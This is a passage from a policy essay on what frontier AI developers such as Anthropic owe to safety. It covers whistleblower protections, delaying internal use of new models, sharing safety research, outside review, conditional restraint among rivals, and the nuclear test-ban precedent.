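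The companies owe something to employees who stay. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report violations of its policy and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But in July 2026 it narrowed its promise to share complete risk reports, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees. Its worry about leaks was reasonable, but the change left fewer people able to notice if a report played down a danger.

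Other people think any slowing is a mistake. Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that any deceleration of AI will cost lives. Amodei takes this concern seriously too. In his September essay, he recalled that his father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later.

The harm from delay is real, but it has to be compared with the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. If the same year lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about 8 million lives on average, and Hubinger's estimate of the danger is over a hundred times that reduction. Andreessen would be right about a delay that did nothing for safety, so a company that slows down has to use the time to make AI safer.

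### Between racing and stopping

A developer can take steps short of closing down, and it has the strongest obligation to take those that require little sacrifice, that rivals could easily copy, and that make a common rule more likely.

One such step is to avoid being the first to raise the pace, as Anthropic roughly did in 2022. It trained the first version of its model Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic probably lost an early lead with consumers by waiting, and the race still began a few months after it held Claude back. Yet the company survived the loss and later caught up.

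Rivals can match this step by waiting, and if they all did, nobody would raise the pace. But one company that refuses can set the pace for all of them. The step also does little for legislation, since legislators may not know about a model that nobody has released.

Amodei prefers to lead and raise standards by example. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says rivals then take more interest in those practices. But he concedes in a footnote that this also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's racing pushes others to race too, and that it could raise standards from second place. He seems right that leading makes a company's influence only somewhat stronger, while the harm is whatever speed the leader adds to the race.

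Delaying internal use of a new model is more valuable now that AI does so much of the work of building AI, and it sets the company back fairly little. If the model makes research 50 percent faster, a company that waits 14 days to use it does 14 days' worth of work at the old pace instead of 21, so it loses a week's worth. A 90-day wait would lose it about six weeks' worth. The company can keep selling its existing products throughout, so the wait reduces its future lead more than its present income.

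On those figures, Anthropic could probably wait longer than 14 days, and Amodei has said it may do so. The Straits Times cites competitive pressure as the reason the wait is 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 he suggested. Competitive pressure can justify a shorter wait than the proposed law would require, but Anthropic should be able to explain why the wait should be 14 days rather than 30.

Rivals could adopt the same wait tomorrow, but they would struggle to trust each other because nobody outside a company can see which model its researchers are using. Embedded evaluators could check, so the wait and the evaluators are much more useful together. A voluntary wait would also help legislators by exposing practical problems before they write a law. For example, a company might use a new model to find errors in its code, which makes the next model safer but also speeds up its development, and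 someone has to decide whether that counts as research to improve capabilities.

A developer usually gives up even less by sharing safety work. It loses some staff time and perhaps a selling point, and rivals can copy a published method without slowing down. But safety research may also speed up the race. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer, grew partly out of safety research and helped turn language models into popular products. A developer should therefore share methods for detecting deception or preventing theft more readily than methods that mainly make a model more useful.

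Publishing safety policies has already helped to produce laws. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind. GovAI counts 11 others that followed and reports that these policies became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* adds that, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies. This is good evidence for Amodei's claim that careful companies can change an industry by example. It is also a reason to regret the weaker promise on pausing, since rivals and legislators may copy that too.

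Outside oversight costs a frontier developer very little. The bigger drawbacks are the risks of leaks and bad publicity. Any rival can also pay for it, and the work trains people whom a future regulator will need. To keep outside reviewers independent, Anthropic's policy excludes those who have a financial interest in the company or whose success depends entirely on working with it and similar companies. The policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Several companies could go further by paying into a common fund and letting an independent board choose the evaluators.

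A company can also limit its losses by making its restraint conditional on that of its rivals. The conditions in the Responsible Scaling Policy are too hard to meet, because a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from its promise to match the safeguards of the others. A series of small steps would be more promising. Anthropic could offer to raise its wait to 30 days once OpenAI adopts 14, and to 60 once Google DeepMind joins them. If OpenAI did nothing, Anthropic would lose only what it is already giving up. It could address the offer to the government to limit the antitrust risk.

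Nuclear testing provides both an encouraging precedent for voluntary restraint and a warning about it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He said the declaration was "no substitute for a formal binding treaty" but hoped it would help achieve one. The three countries signed a treaty banning such tests less than two months later. Negotiations had been going on for years, so his announcement wasn't the only cause. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is also far easier to detect than a research team using a forbidden model.

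Anthropic could soon make an offer of this kind. It plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In the framework, Anthropic could state how long it will wait if nobody joins it, and how much longer it will wait each time a rival joins.
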